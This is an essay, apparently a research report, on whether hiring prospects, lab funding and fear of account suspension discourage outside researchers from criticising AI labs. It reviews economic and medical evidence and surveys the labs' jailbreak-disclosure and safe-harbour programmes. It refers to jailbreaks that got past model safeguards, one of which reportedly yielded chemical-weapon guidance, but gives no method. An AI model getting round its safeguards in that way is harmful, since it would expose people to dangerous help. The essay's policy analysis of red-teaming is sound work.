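However, the nonprofit 80,000 Hours published in full an interview, *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, in which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed strongly with its guidance on lab jobs. Mowshowitz accepted that people could do real safety work at a lab they had judged carefully, but he objected to people helping to build more capable models in order to gain experience or influence.

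### Evidence from other industries

Economists have measured how people treat companies that may later employ them. They call the movement of staff between an industry and its overseers a revolving door, and they have two opposing theories about its effects. One is that overseers go easy on companies they hope will hire them. In *The Job Rating Game* (2019), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Elisabeth Kempf quotes the former congressman Barney Frank, who thought it was against human nature to criticise a company and then hope it hires you. The other theory is that the prospect of a job encourages overseers to be accurate or tough, because that can show employers their skill.

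The most detailed evidence of leniency comes from a study of patent examiners. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked more than a million applications at the US Patent and Trademark Office to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. These were mainly law firms that file applications for inventors, and they paid far better than the patent office. An examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney could earn up to $160,000.

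Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. If an examiner would normally approve 60 of a firm's 100 applications (an invented figure), they would approve about 68 to 71 at that higher rate. Examiners can't just choose easy applications from firms they like, because the patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical specialty.

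Examiners don't know which firms will have vacancies when they want to leave, and people often choose jobs by location, so Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked at other firms in the eventual employer's ZIP code. Grant rates for those firms were 6.2% to 11% higher. Examiners were most lenient in years when firms were hiring. Those who later left for a firm also favoured firms near the university they had attended, while examiners who stayed at the office didn't. Friendships formed through granting patents can't explain the preference for firms near their universities, because the examiners chose their universities before they decided any applications.

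The leniency also affected patent quality. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations than would otherwise be expected. Citations are a common but rough measure of a patent's value.

Tabakovic and Wollmann say that a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same figures as an explicit deal, though Chicago Booth Review presented their study as proof of a quid pro quo. They add that the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder, so the revolving door could have benefits that their data can't measure.

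The leniency towards nearby firms is the most relevant result for AI. A student who hopes some lab will have an opening next year is in a similar position to an examiner who doesn't yet know which firm will be hiring. Even without an offer or a threat from any lab, the student has a reason to be gentle with all of them.

Credit analysts, who judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, showed a narrower bias. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) used other agencies' ratings to estimate the rating an analyst would have given without a conflict of interest. They found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before moving to them, but found no sign that they inflated other companies' ratings. The effect was modest, about 10% of a standard deviation according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

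Kempf's research on analysts at Moody's, one of the largest rating agencies, supports parts of both predictions. Analysts who later left for banks did not on average perform differently when rating their future employers, but they performed worse on those ratings in their last year at the agency, ProMarket reports. Tabakovic and Wollmann report that Kempf also found this group to be more accurate overall. Good work may have attracted the banks, and some analysts may then have favoured the bank they were about to join. If AI researchers behave the same way, any softening of their criticism should be greatest in the months around an application.

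The main evidence for toughness comes from lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. A 2015 study by deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, which Tabakovic and Wollmann summarise, found that law firms defending companies against the SEC hired its harsher prosecutors. These prosecutors hadn't been especially harsh towards the firms' own clients. Chicago Booth Review cites a count of 789 notices in five years from former SEC staff who intended to represent outside companies before the agency.

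A law firm that defends clients against the SEC has good reason to want a tough prosecutor, because someone who won hard cases for the regulator knows how to fight them. The prosecutor also never accused the law firm itself of wrongdoing, only other companies.

Overseers can also become sympathetic to an industry without calculating what they might gain. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) cites research suggesting that the revolving door may expose regulators to cultural biases when it involves the heads of SEC divisions. The post argues more generally that the revolving door's effects vary by agency.

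### Which pattern fits AI hiring

AI labs pay people to find flaws in their models, so publishing a way to break a model's safeguards, or evidence that it gives dangerous answers, is a good way to apply for a job. The lab can usually fix the flaw, and the author hasn't accused anyone of lying. The hope of being hired is therefore more likely to encourage this kind of criticism, as it seems to encourage tough enforcement by SEC lawyers, than to discourage it, as it seems to make patent examiners more lenient toward firms that might hire them.

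Criticism of a company's conduct, such as an argument that a lab broke a public commitment, lobbied against rules it claimed to support, or misdescribed a safety test, may still show a researcher's skill. But it embarrasses the people who will read the researcher's job application, and they can't fix the problem with a software update. The credit analysts are a closer comparison here because the company they judged was also their future employer.

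A doctoral student who finds that a lab can't have run a safety test the way it said has both a technical analysis and an accusation against the lab. The analysis would impress a hiring manager, but the accusation might not. The student could publish the analysis and leave readers to work out that the lab's statement was false. The paper would be useful and would look like independent scrutiny, but it would omit the point that matters most to regulators and the public. If hiring incentives do affect outsiders, they are likely to do so by discouraging accusations like this one, so even many papers on models' flaws can't show that researchers feel free to criticise the companies.

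It also matters which lab the research criticizes. A researcher who exposes misconduct at OpenAI and then applies to Anthropic is in much the same position as the prosecutor, who accused companies other than the future employer. The result might even help the application, though probably less if the misconduct were common to every lab.

The percentages from the patent office don't carry over to AI. An examiner has to approve or reject every application, and the office records the decision. A job seeker has no duty to judge a lab, so they can stay silent without writing anything false or leaving a record for economists to study. Silence is therefore easier for job seekers than leniency was for the examiners. However, the examiners dealt with the same firms year after year and could do them many small favours, while most students will never discover anything that a lab would not want published.

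### Critics the labs hired, and applicants they turned down

Publicly criticising one lab doesn't always stop a person from being hired by another. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products. Anthropic hired him the same month. But Leike was a senior researcher whom any lab would have wanted, he already worked in the industry, and he had criticised a competitor of his new employer, so his case offers little reassurance to a student who has criticised Anthropic and wants to work there.

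Labs have also recruited academics who study the harm AI might do. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reported in July 2026 that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May, from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia. All three study AI's effect on jobs and had impressive records as independent scholars. A lab evidently doesn't require its recruits to have avoided subjects that are awkward for the lab. But research on whether AI will destroy jobs is about the technology as a whole, and an economist can do it for years without accusing any company of misconduct. Some observers quoted in the article worry that corporate backing may affect how researchers approach their work once they are hired.

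A more telling case would be a lab hiring a junior outsider who had publicly accused it of misconduct, but no clear example seems to be public. No applicant appears to have shown publicly that a lab rejected them because of their criticism, either.

The lack of proven cases in which a lab rejected someone for criticizing it is weak evidence that labs tolerate critics. Suppose a lab hires 2% of qualified applicants and treats critics like everyone else. If ten critics apply, the chance that it rejects all ten is 0.98^10, or about 82%. The ten might compare notes and conclude, on almost no evidence, that the lab had a blacklist. A lab that did have a blacklist could point out that it rejects nearly everyone. With a hundred critics, the chance of rejecting all of them by the same process falls to about 13%, so a hundred rejections would begin to suggest a blacklist, but only to someone who knew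 about every application.

An audit experiment could separate these possibilities. Economists use such experiments to detect hiring discrimination, by sending employers pairs of applications that are identical except for one detail. Here the detail would be an article criticising the lab's conduct. If the article cut the rate of interview invitations from 10% to 5%, researchers would need about 430 applications of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would be difficult in a field this small, where staff reading an application for a safety job could quickly discover that nobody had ever met the applicant.

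## Academics who take lab grants and compute credits

Professors with secure posts don't need a lab to hire them, but they may need one to pay for their doctoral students, field experiments or computing. If academics with lab money criticise the labs less than their colleagues do, they may be holding back because of the money (self-censorship). But the lab may instead have funded people who already thought well of it (selection), or the money may have led them to study questions in which the lab's faults never come up (agenda shift).

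Counting critical papers alone can't distinguish self-censorship from other effects of lab funding. Suppose a lab funds 50 of the 100 academics in a small field, and over the next year the funded half publishes five papers that criticise the lab while the other half publishes ten. If the funded academics found ten faults and kept five to themselves, self-censorship has deprived the public of five criticisms. If the lab chose mild people who would only ever have written five such papers, the public has lost nothing so far. If the funded academics spent half the year on other work and found only five faults, nobody is hiding anything, but five faults remain undiscovered.

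A researcher could detect selection by checking what recipients wrote before they got funding or credits, and agenda shift by checking whether they changed topics afterwards. To detect self-censorship, the researcher would also need to know what recipients believed but left out of their work.

### How far technology money reaches

The best-known count of technology money in computer science is now several years old. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, looked up the tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They searched for funding and jobs from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. These were the results for professors whose history they could establish:

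| Group | Direct funding from a listed company | Any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding |
|---|---|---|
| All computer scientists | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those who work on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Those with a recent paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 97% figure covers whole careers, so it counts a professor who once did a summer internship at IBM. It also leaves out 16 of the 49 professors with ethics papers, because Abdalla and Abdalla couldn't find enough information about them. This probably makes the percentages too high, since a professor with a Google award will usually list it, while one who never had an award may list nothing and be left out. Of all 49, 65% had a known tie.

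At these four universities, direct funding was as common among AI researchers in general as among those who wrote about ethics, so companies don't seem to have singled out ethicists for grants.

These counts indicate roughly how many academics might have had something to lose. They don't measure self-censorship, selection or agenda shift, because Abdalla and Abdalla didn't compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote.

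Abdalla and Abdalla drew their evidence of how funders behave from tobacco companies, whose internal documents became public through lawsuits. By 1986 the industry's Council for Tobacco Research had spent more than $130 million on outside research, which had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually decided what to fund, and they refused proposals that accepted that nicotine was addictive. They looked for projects that blamed lung cancer on other causes, such as keeping pet birds. The tobacco record therefore shows funders selecting projects and deliberately shifting the research agenda.

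Imperial Tobacco punished the University of Toronto by ending its support for a law conference there after the university's law students helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. A dean who remembered that would have had good reason to worry about the next grant.

Abdalla and Abdalla had no comparable documents from technology companies, so they didn't claim that the companies meant to distort research. They say they chose tobacco partly for the gut reaction it provokes, because early readers of their paper couldn't see how funding might sway anyone. The tobacco comparison shows what a funder can do to research, but it isn't evidence that AI labs do the same.

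Their closest example of possible self-censorship is the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto that got about a third of its money from industry. They observed that it had stayed largely quiet about ethical problems involving its funders, although it employed some of the best-known researchers on fairness. They thought the risk of losing the money must have had some effect, but acknowledged that it might not be the reason. The institute's faculty had included a Google vice-president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia, so its silence could equally reflect who worked there. Its fairness researchers also treated fairness as a mathematical problem, so they may have had no opinion about a company's conduct to withhold.

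### Ties that authors don't disclose

A newer count is more careful, though it covers research on social media rather than AI. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) collected 295 articles from Science, Nature, PNAS and four related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted only ties within each journal's disclosure window, which ranges from three to five years.

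They found such ties for 49% of the articles, but only 20% gave any sign of one, even in the acknowledgements. Among the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

Not all of these ties are damning. The most common was collaboration with a company's employees, and a tie to Google counted even if the article was about Twitter. But the search also missed a great deal. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public records had captured only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

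Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a company tie, and the best-connected tenth accounted for 79% of all the years of company support. But almost all authors with six or more papers in these journals had a tie, as did 34% of the academics who edited the papers and about 30% of the reviewers who let the journals name them. A junior researcher who has never taken company money might still worry that a paper attacking Meta will be edited or reviewed by someone who has. Bak-Coleman and colleagues didn't ask whether junior researchers have this worry.

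Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and rare in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harm that a platform causes. This pattern could come from agenda shift or from selection, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell which. They didn't measure whether findings on the same topic were more favorable to a funder, so they couldn't have detected self-censorship.

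Someone could extend their method to look for self-censorship, since many academics have ties to only one company. If these academics criticised that company less than its rivals when studying the same topic, neither a change of subject nor a general fondness for technology companies would explain the difference, though a sincere liking for the funder still could.

The study's disclosures are a small piece of evidence that such ties don't silence everyone. The researchers included Meta and Microsoft in the study despite having ties to both. West was named as senior personnel on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018, though West received no money from it, and two of the researchers belong to a centre that has taken funding and cloud computing credits from Microsoft.

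### How funding changes what a field studies

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, by the same four researchers, explains how money could produce this pattern. In what they call industrial selection, a company picks from a varied group of scientists those whose methods and opinions suit it, and funds them without interfering in their work. The funded scientists publish more, win promotion and become influential, which spreads their view of the subject. Over twenty years, this selection can change a whole field, even if it does the public no harm in the first year.

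A company can also pay for sound research into other causes of the harm it does. Coca-Cola funded extensive work on the link between sitting too much and obesity. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or helped with research on labels and "nudges" that discourage people from sharing bad posts. Such research may be correct and useful, but it treats users as the problem and draws attention away from how the platforms work.

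The paper also gives an example of how hard it would be to spot a softened finding in print. Meta's researchers once reported benefits to well-being using a lenient test, which accepts a result if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 10% of the time. Academics who worked with Meta on the 2020 US election used a stricter standard. They found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump when people left the platform. Chance alone would produce a result that large 1.5% of the time, or 7.6% after correcting for the number of outcomes they tested. They reported no significant effect because 7.6% is above the usual 5% limit, though the result would have passed the lenient test.

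Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, so a reader can't tell whether an academic did it to protect Meta or simply to be rigorous. The paper uses examples to make a good case that selection and agenda shift happen in technology research, but it doesn't estimate how common either one is or offer a test for self-censorship.

If funded work gets more attention, the questions its researchers choose will matter more. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, and identifies each paper's funders from its acknowledgements. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Company-funded papers also cited one another slightly more than expected.

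Companies may have picked the strongest teams, or their money and computers may have made the work better. Either would raise citations without making anyone friendlier to the companies. Gnewuch and Ruas didn't examine what researchers wrote about their funders, and most technical papers wouldn't have contained criticism of a company anyway. Their results are consistent with companies choosing talented researchers, but can't be used to tell whether companies favored friendly ones, or whether researchers censored themselves or moved away from awkward questions.

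The data also end in 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared, and leave out NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, because the database didn't cover it. Reassuringly, companies funded about 10% of the papers from that period, while public bodies and nonprofits funded about 51%, so most funded academics then had alternatives to company funding.

### The evidence from medicine

Medicine has far more evidence linking industry money to favourable findings. The standard summary is *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research. The review covered 75 earlier papers, mostly on drugs. Studies with company sponsorship were 27% more likely than others to report that a treatment worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion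 about a drug, about 67 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

A drug company often designs the trial it pays for. It can choose a weak rival treatment to compare its drug with, set the doses, keep control of the data and leave a disappointing result unpublished. It can also fund the drugs most likely to succeed. A sponsored trial can therefore turn out well for the company even if every author writes exactly what they think.

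The review also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies. This comes closer to self-censorship, because authors who write a more favorable conclusion than their data support have at least seen the data. But they may believe the conclusion, or the company's staff may have written it.

In the mid-1990s, doctors were arguing about whether calcium-channel antagonists, a class of heart and blood-pressure drugs, were safe. For *Conflict of Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists* (1998), Stelfox and colleagues sorted articles in that debate into supportive, neutral and critical ones, then asked the authors about their finances. Among supportive authors, 96% had financial ties to companies that made the drugs, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critical ones.

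The gap is large, but the study can't separate self-censorship from selection. A company looking for speakers and consultants will naturally approach doctors who already like its drug. Supportive authors were also more likely to have ties to drug companies in general, whatever those companies made, so some of the gap may just reflect a difference between doctors who worked with industry and doctors who didn't. More than a third of the critics criticised the drugs even though they had ties to the manufacturers.

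The medical percentages don't apply to AI labs. Many teams test the same drug, with and without company money, so a reviewer can compare their results. Nobody has a similar set of studies on whether one lab kept its promises. Drug companies also gain much of their influence by controlling trials, while Anthropic's rules for science credits don't let it approve or delay papers. A drug company usually pays researchers to study its own product, but much of the labs' money goes to biology, mathematics and labour economics, where a grantee may never have reason to judge the lab.

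Nobody outside an AI lab can test its unreleased models without the lab's permission. In this respect, academics who study AI are worse off than doctors, whose hospitals can buy a drug and run their own trial.

### Why compute credits probably matter less

None of these studies separates compute credits from cash. Credits probably don't silence many people who study the labs, because safety researchers usually receive $1,000 in credits, which is easy to replace. The much larger awards mostly go to people in other sciences, who are unlikely to discover that a lab has misdescribed a safety test. Credits are more likely to silence people who have both a large award and a reason to look closely at the lab, such as a computer scientist whose whole group runs its experiments on donated credits.

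Credits are more likely to affect which models people study. Someone with free use of Claude will tend to run experiments on Claude, and may find its faults before anyone finds a rival's. In that case, the credits increase scrutiny of the company that gave them, but only of faults in its model. A researcher who wants to check whether Anthropic kept a public commitment needs documents and time, which credits don't provide.

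### The dispute over Anthropic's $200 million

In September 2026, the philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor, one of the four researchers behind the two studies of technology funding, published a blog post titled *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money*. O'Connor (2026) asked what the "funding-starved" social sciences would risk by taking $200 million from Anthropic. The sum and the recipients match those of the Economic Futures Research Fund, which Anthropic had opened that summer.

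Her published research explains why the money could do harm even if every grantee is honest. If a company funds accurate studies of questions it finds comfortable, the literature as a whole can mislead people without containing any false papers. On this view, the main dangers for an economist who takes Anthropic's money are selection and agenda shift.

Anthropic says the fund is meant to find out which programmes would make the economy more resilient, spread the gains from AI and limit the harm from disruption. It wants workers, companies and governments to have room to adapt. One idea is a "fire drill", in which a US state would rapidly expand its best job programmes to see whether they still work when scaled up. Another is to pay people a livable income for years and track their health, families and use of time. A third would compare workplace AI that employees helped design with AI that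 managers imposed.

All of these studies could be valuable, but they start from the assumption that AI will disrupt work and examine how society should cope. None of the fund's five priorities covers whether labs should release their systems more slowly. The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans made a similar complaint about the labs' funding in the New York Times that month. In *How should social science think about AI?*, Farrell (2026) quotes their view that the labs are "more interested in smoothing the A.I. transition than questioning it". Matias (2026) shared a passage from the Times article in which the three warn that industry money "will skew public debate" if public funding disappears.

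Farrell suspects that senior people at the labs want to learn how to make an unpopular technology more acceptable, but accepts that some people at the labs do care about the public interest.

The same facts can also be used to argue for taking the money. According to Farrell, the Trump administration is eliminating the National Science Foundation's support for political science, economics and sociology. An economist who couldn't otherwise run a large study isn't abandoning a more critical project to run one for Anthropic. Few other funders could pay for a trial costing $5 million to $30 million, and governments will need the results if many people lose their jobs. Anthropic also invites research on taxes that it would have to pay, and wants grantees to publish what they learn as they go, which would make an unwelcome result harder to suppress.

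These are good reasons to accept a grant, but they also make it riskier to offend Anthropic afterwards. A research group with three possible funders can survive losing one, but a group that has only Anthropic left could close if it loses the company's goodwill.

The size of the new grants makes this worse. Under the earlier programme, Anthropic gave economists $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 in credits, for projects lasting up to six months, and encouraged PhD students to apply. The smallest direct grant from the new fund is 20 times the largest of these earlier grants. An economist who lost a $50,000 grant might have to let an assistant go. A $10 million trial could easily pay a dozen people for several years, and the professor in charge would have to think about all their jobs before publicly accusing Anthropic of anything. Junior staff might be careful too, even if nobody asked them to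 be.

A large university can stand up to a company more easily than a student can, and Anthropic would look bad if it dropped a respected economist for speaking out. The fund is also too new to have a track record. If its grantees say little about Anthropic's conduct, that alone won't prove self-censorship, since most economists who study job training have never written about the conduct of AI labs.

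### Whether academic careers reward criticism

Some philosophers think career pressure instead encourages criticism of AI. Königs (2025) argues in *The Negativity Crisis of AI Ethics* that academics who write about AI ethics have to be negative about AI to succeed.

Königs argues in three steps that AI ethicists are rewarded for finding things wrong with AI. First, most philosophers work on long-standing puzzles, such as free will, but AI ethicists mainly comment on new technology as it appears. Second, an unwritten rule stops them from simply welcoming that technology. Reviewers would find it odd if a paper argued only that ChatGPT is good for educational justice because it gives everyone cheap access to learning, even if the claim were true and important. Third, academics must publish and win grants to keep their jobs, and a grant application has to describe a problem that needs research.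 Königs concludes that the field's picture of AI is one-sided and too gloomy.

Königs admits that the unwritten rule is partly a guess. In support, he points out that bad news gives readers a reason to act, while good news mostly just pleases them, so journals have some grounds for preferring bad news. He doesn't compare how often journals accept positive and negative papers. His argument is also partly about self-censorship, by optimists who keep quiet to protect their careers. The evidence for it has the same gap as the evidence about lab money, since nobody has measured what these philosophers believe but leave out.

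*Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay on the Open Questions blog, uses Königs's argument to answer an open letter in which more than 150 philosophers asked journals to make authors disclose ties to the AI industry. The essay's author, an AI enthusiast who has taken no industry money, supports disclosure but thinks that a few funded enthusiasts hardly matter in a field so hostile to AI, and may even make the field more balanced.

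The essay also points out that other funders shape research. The Mellon Foundation, which dominates grants in the humanities, decided in 2020 to put social justice first in all its funding, and some academics have described twisting their projects to fit. Industry money is therefore not the only kind that can cause agenda shift and distort research, though that doesn't make industry money harmless.

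Königs is probably right that a philosopher can do well by criticising AI. But the subjects he lists are privacy, manipulation, lost jobs, unclear responsibility for what machines do, and the difficulty of giving AI human values. The essay adds surveillance, biased algorithms and environmental damage. These are mostly problems with the technology or the industry as a whole. A philosopher can write about them for decades without claiming that OpenAI broke a particular promise or Anthropic misreported a particular test.

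The rewards Königs describes don't extend easily to accusations of that kind. To publish in a philosophy journal, an author usually needs a new concept or argument, and one company's broken promise is neither, unless the author can draw a general lesson from it. The company may then become an example in a footnote. Scholars in law or media studies may get more credit for investigating a named company, but Königs's argument is about philosophers.

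His argument therefore doesn't rule out self-censorship about the labs. Academics could publish a lot about the dangers of AI while saying little about what any particular lab has done.

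## Researchers who can lose access or face legal threats

A researcher who wants no job at a lab and takes no money from it may still need an account there. Outsiders without a special agreement test released models as paying customers, so they must accept the lab's terms of service, which are a legal contract. The terms require them to follow a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model. If researchers break the policy, they breach the contract, and the lab can close their account or, in principle, sue.

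A lab that closes a researcher's account over a test has penalized the researcher. A researcher who drops a test to avoid losing their account is acting on a feared penalty, and the lab may never have closed an account for that reason. Other researchers can't get access to what they want to study, so the public loses their work even though nobody has punished or frightened them.

### How a rule against misuse deters a test

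Labs write usage policies to stop people from using models for fraud, weapons and abuse, but red-teamers break the same rules to find faults. Labs screen requests partly with automated classifiers, which flag suspicious text but can't distinguish a researcher from a criminal. A researcher can therefore lose her account before anyone at the company has heard of her or decided to silence her.

OpenAI has acknowledged this problem in computer security. When it announced a scheme to give trusted defenders easier access to its models, it noted that a request to find weaknesses in code could come from someone repairing it or someone planning an attack. It admitted that restrictions meant to prevent harm had "historically created friction for good-faith work".

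A suspension can disrupt much more than the test that caused it, because researchers use the same account for other work. Suppose the doctoral student from the earlier example thinks there is a 5% risk that a test will lead to suspension. If the student uses the account only for that test and a suspension would waste 20 working days, the expected loss is one day. If the student also runs thesis experiments on the account and a suspension would set them back 200 days, the expected loss is ten days, which may be longer than the test would take.

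Skipping the test is a shift in research agenda rather than self-censorship. Publishing a test carries its own risk, because the methods section of a paper on a model's safeguards can amount to a signed statement that the researchers broke the usage policy. Someone who has found a fault may withhold it for that reason, which is self-censorship even if the lab would have been glad to learn of it.

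### The 2024 safe harbour proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. Six prohibited much of the research that finds flaws in models. Cohere, the exception, allowed stress tests and attacks on its API if researchers disclosed the results properly, according to a summary that some of the same researchers wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Even Cohere made no explicit legal promise.

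Researchers also had little idea what would happen if they broke a company's usage policy. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their policies, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed evidence of an appeals process. Several companies had a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to take action against people who test a product in good faith under stated rules. But these promises mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account. Anthropic and Meta also kept "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, so researchers couldn't be sure in advance that they were covered.

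The paper has some evidence of actual penalties. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity and gave no total, so readers can't tell how risky such research was. They also described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

The paper's one detailed case involves Midjourney, an image-generator company that isn't a frontier lab. The artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's 23 authors, investigated whether Midjourney's model reproduced other people's work. The company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it banned his credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open another account. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if a customer's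 copyright infringement cost the company money, "we're going to come find You".

Longpre and colleagues based their account of feared penalties on informal discussions among themselves and with others who test models. They reported that many researchers wait to see what happens to whoever goes first, and that some may delay a study or choose a milder test. Researchers may also share sensitive findings only with close contacts. The paper attributes this partly to a lack of guidance about what is responsible to publish, which isn't the same as fear. Longpre and colleagues admitted that their discussions left out anyone the rules had deterred completely. However, all 23 of them put their names to a paper criticising companies whose models they study.

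Researchers had less reason to fear a lawsuit than a suspension. American law lets companies sue people who enter computer systems without authorisation, and security researchers had been targeted under that law. Companies can also sue people who get around technical protections on copyrighted work. The paper's example from generative AI involved two large organisations. The New York Times had sued OpenAI, which argued in its defence that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking. A student without a lawyer might still find that argument worrying. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, and research on bias or dangerous advice may not count as security research.

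Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two voluntary commitments. One was a legal safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith, and would no longer be the only judge of good faith. It would also waive any terms that forbid the tests. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep dangerous details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

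A company that has promised not to sue can still close a researcher's account, so "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" also proposes a technical safe harbour. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers' accounts, reinstate those it had wrongly restricted, and run a transparent appeals process. It would also promise not to limit research on the grounds that the results might be against its interests. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers, so that a lab wouldn't choose who evaluates it.

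To address the objection that criminals could pose as researchers, Longpre and colleagues proposed basing protection on what people did, which a court or reviewer could check afterwards. That works well for lawsuits, which come after the fact, but less well for automated screening, which has to stop a dangerous request at once, so they wanted either approval in advance or a quick way to restore an account. They also saw that a lab could undermine the scheme by working with only a few approving bodies and leaving out the more critical ones.

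More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). Even if it had been fully adopted, it would mainly have helped people who test models. Someone who finds a broken promise by comparing a lab's public statements hasn't breached a usage policy, and a safe harbour wouldn't protect them from losing a job offer or a grant.

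### What the labs had adopted by late 2026

OpenAI was the first to act, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the paper. In the July 2024 version of its bug bounty rules, OpenAI promised to protect research on "model issues" that followed the rules, although it would rarely pay for such research. Those rules overrode any conflicting terms in its other agreements. Researchers had to keep vulnerabilities confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. In June 2026, OpenAI still encouraged "responsible vulnerability research" on its disclosure page, but made no legal promise there and referred readers to the bounty rules for details.

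Anthropic's promise is narrower. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), the company promises not to pursue people who look for security flaws if it decides they acted in good faith. The policy excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of Anthropic's models. Anthropic welcomes emailed reports of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), but that isn't a promise to leave the sender's account open. In May 2026, its public bounty rules still excluded jailbreaks, and they didn't waive the usage policy or protect researchers against suspension.

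Researchers can get explicit permission by joining a private programme. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, successful applicants get free access to a model for authorised red-teaming. The company pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across a wide range of harmful biological questions. But participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't discuss a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

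In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty for problems such as outsiders hijacking a user's AI agent. The bounty excluded jailbreaks, but OpenAI invited researchers to apply for occasional private bounties on particular harms. The non-disclosure agreement for such programmes covers all findings and communications, according to OpenAI's terms as quoted in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

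Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that once the lab has fixed a flaw, such an agreement mainly protects the lab's reputation. Researchers must accept this contractual restriction or lose access to the programme.

In 2026 Anthropic launched a more open channel for reporting jailbreaks that make its Fable 5 model useful for cyberattacks. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can warn other affected labs, and they can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The channel followed the US government's reported decision to cut off access to Fable 5 within days of the model's launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why this channel exists and there is no equivalent for biological weapons.

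| Programme | Who can take part | Does it cover tests of the model's behaviour? | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bug bounty, 2024 rules | Open to the public | Protected, but rarely paid | When OpenAI authorises it, ideally within 90 days |
| OpenAI's private biological bounties | Successful applicants | Yes | Findings stay under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's security disclosure policy | Open to the public | No | After agreeing the timing |
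| Anthropic's biological jailbreak bounty | Successful applicants | Yes | Only with consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's cyber channel for Fable 5 | Open to the public | Yes, for cyber jailbreaks | After agreeing the timing |

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google says such problems take long-term work to fix, and relies on feedback buttons inside its products. SpaceXAI provides an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The company sent only an automated reply and imposed no penalty.

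Barton-Cooper and Gleave also had something to lose by publishing this. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests unreleased models for many of the labs they criticised.

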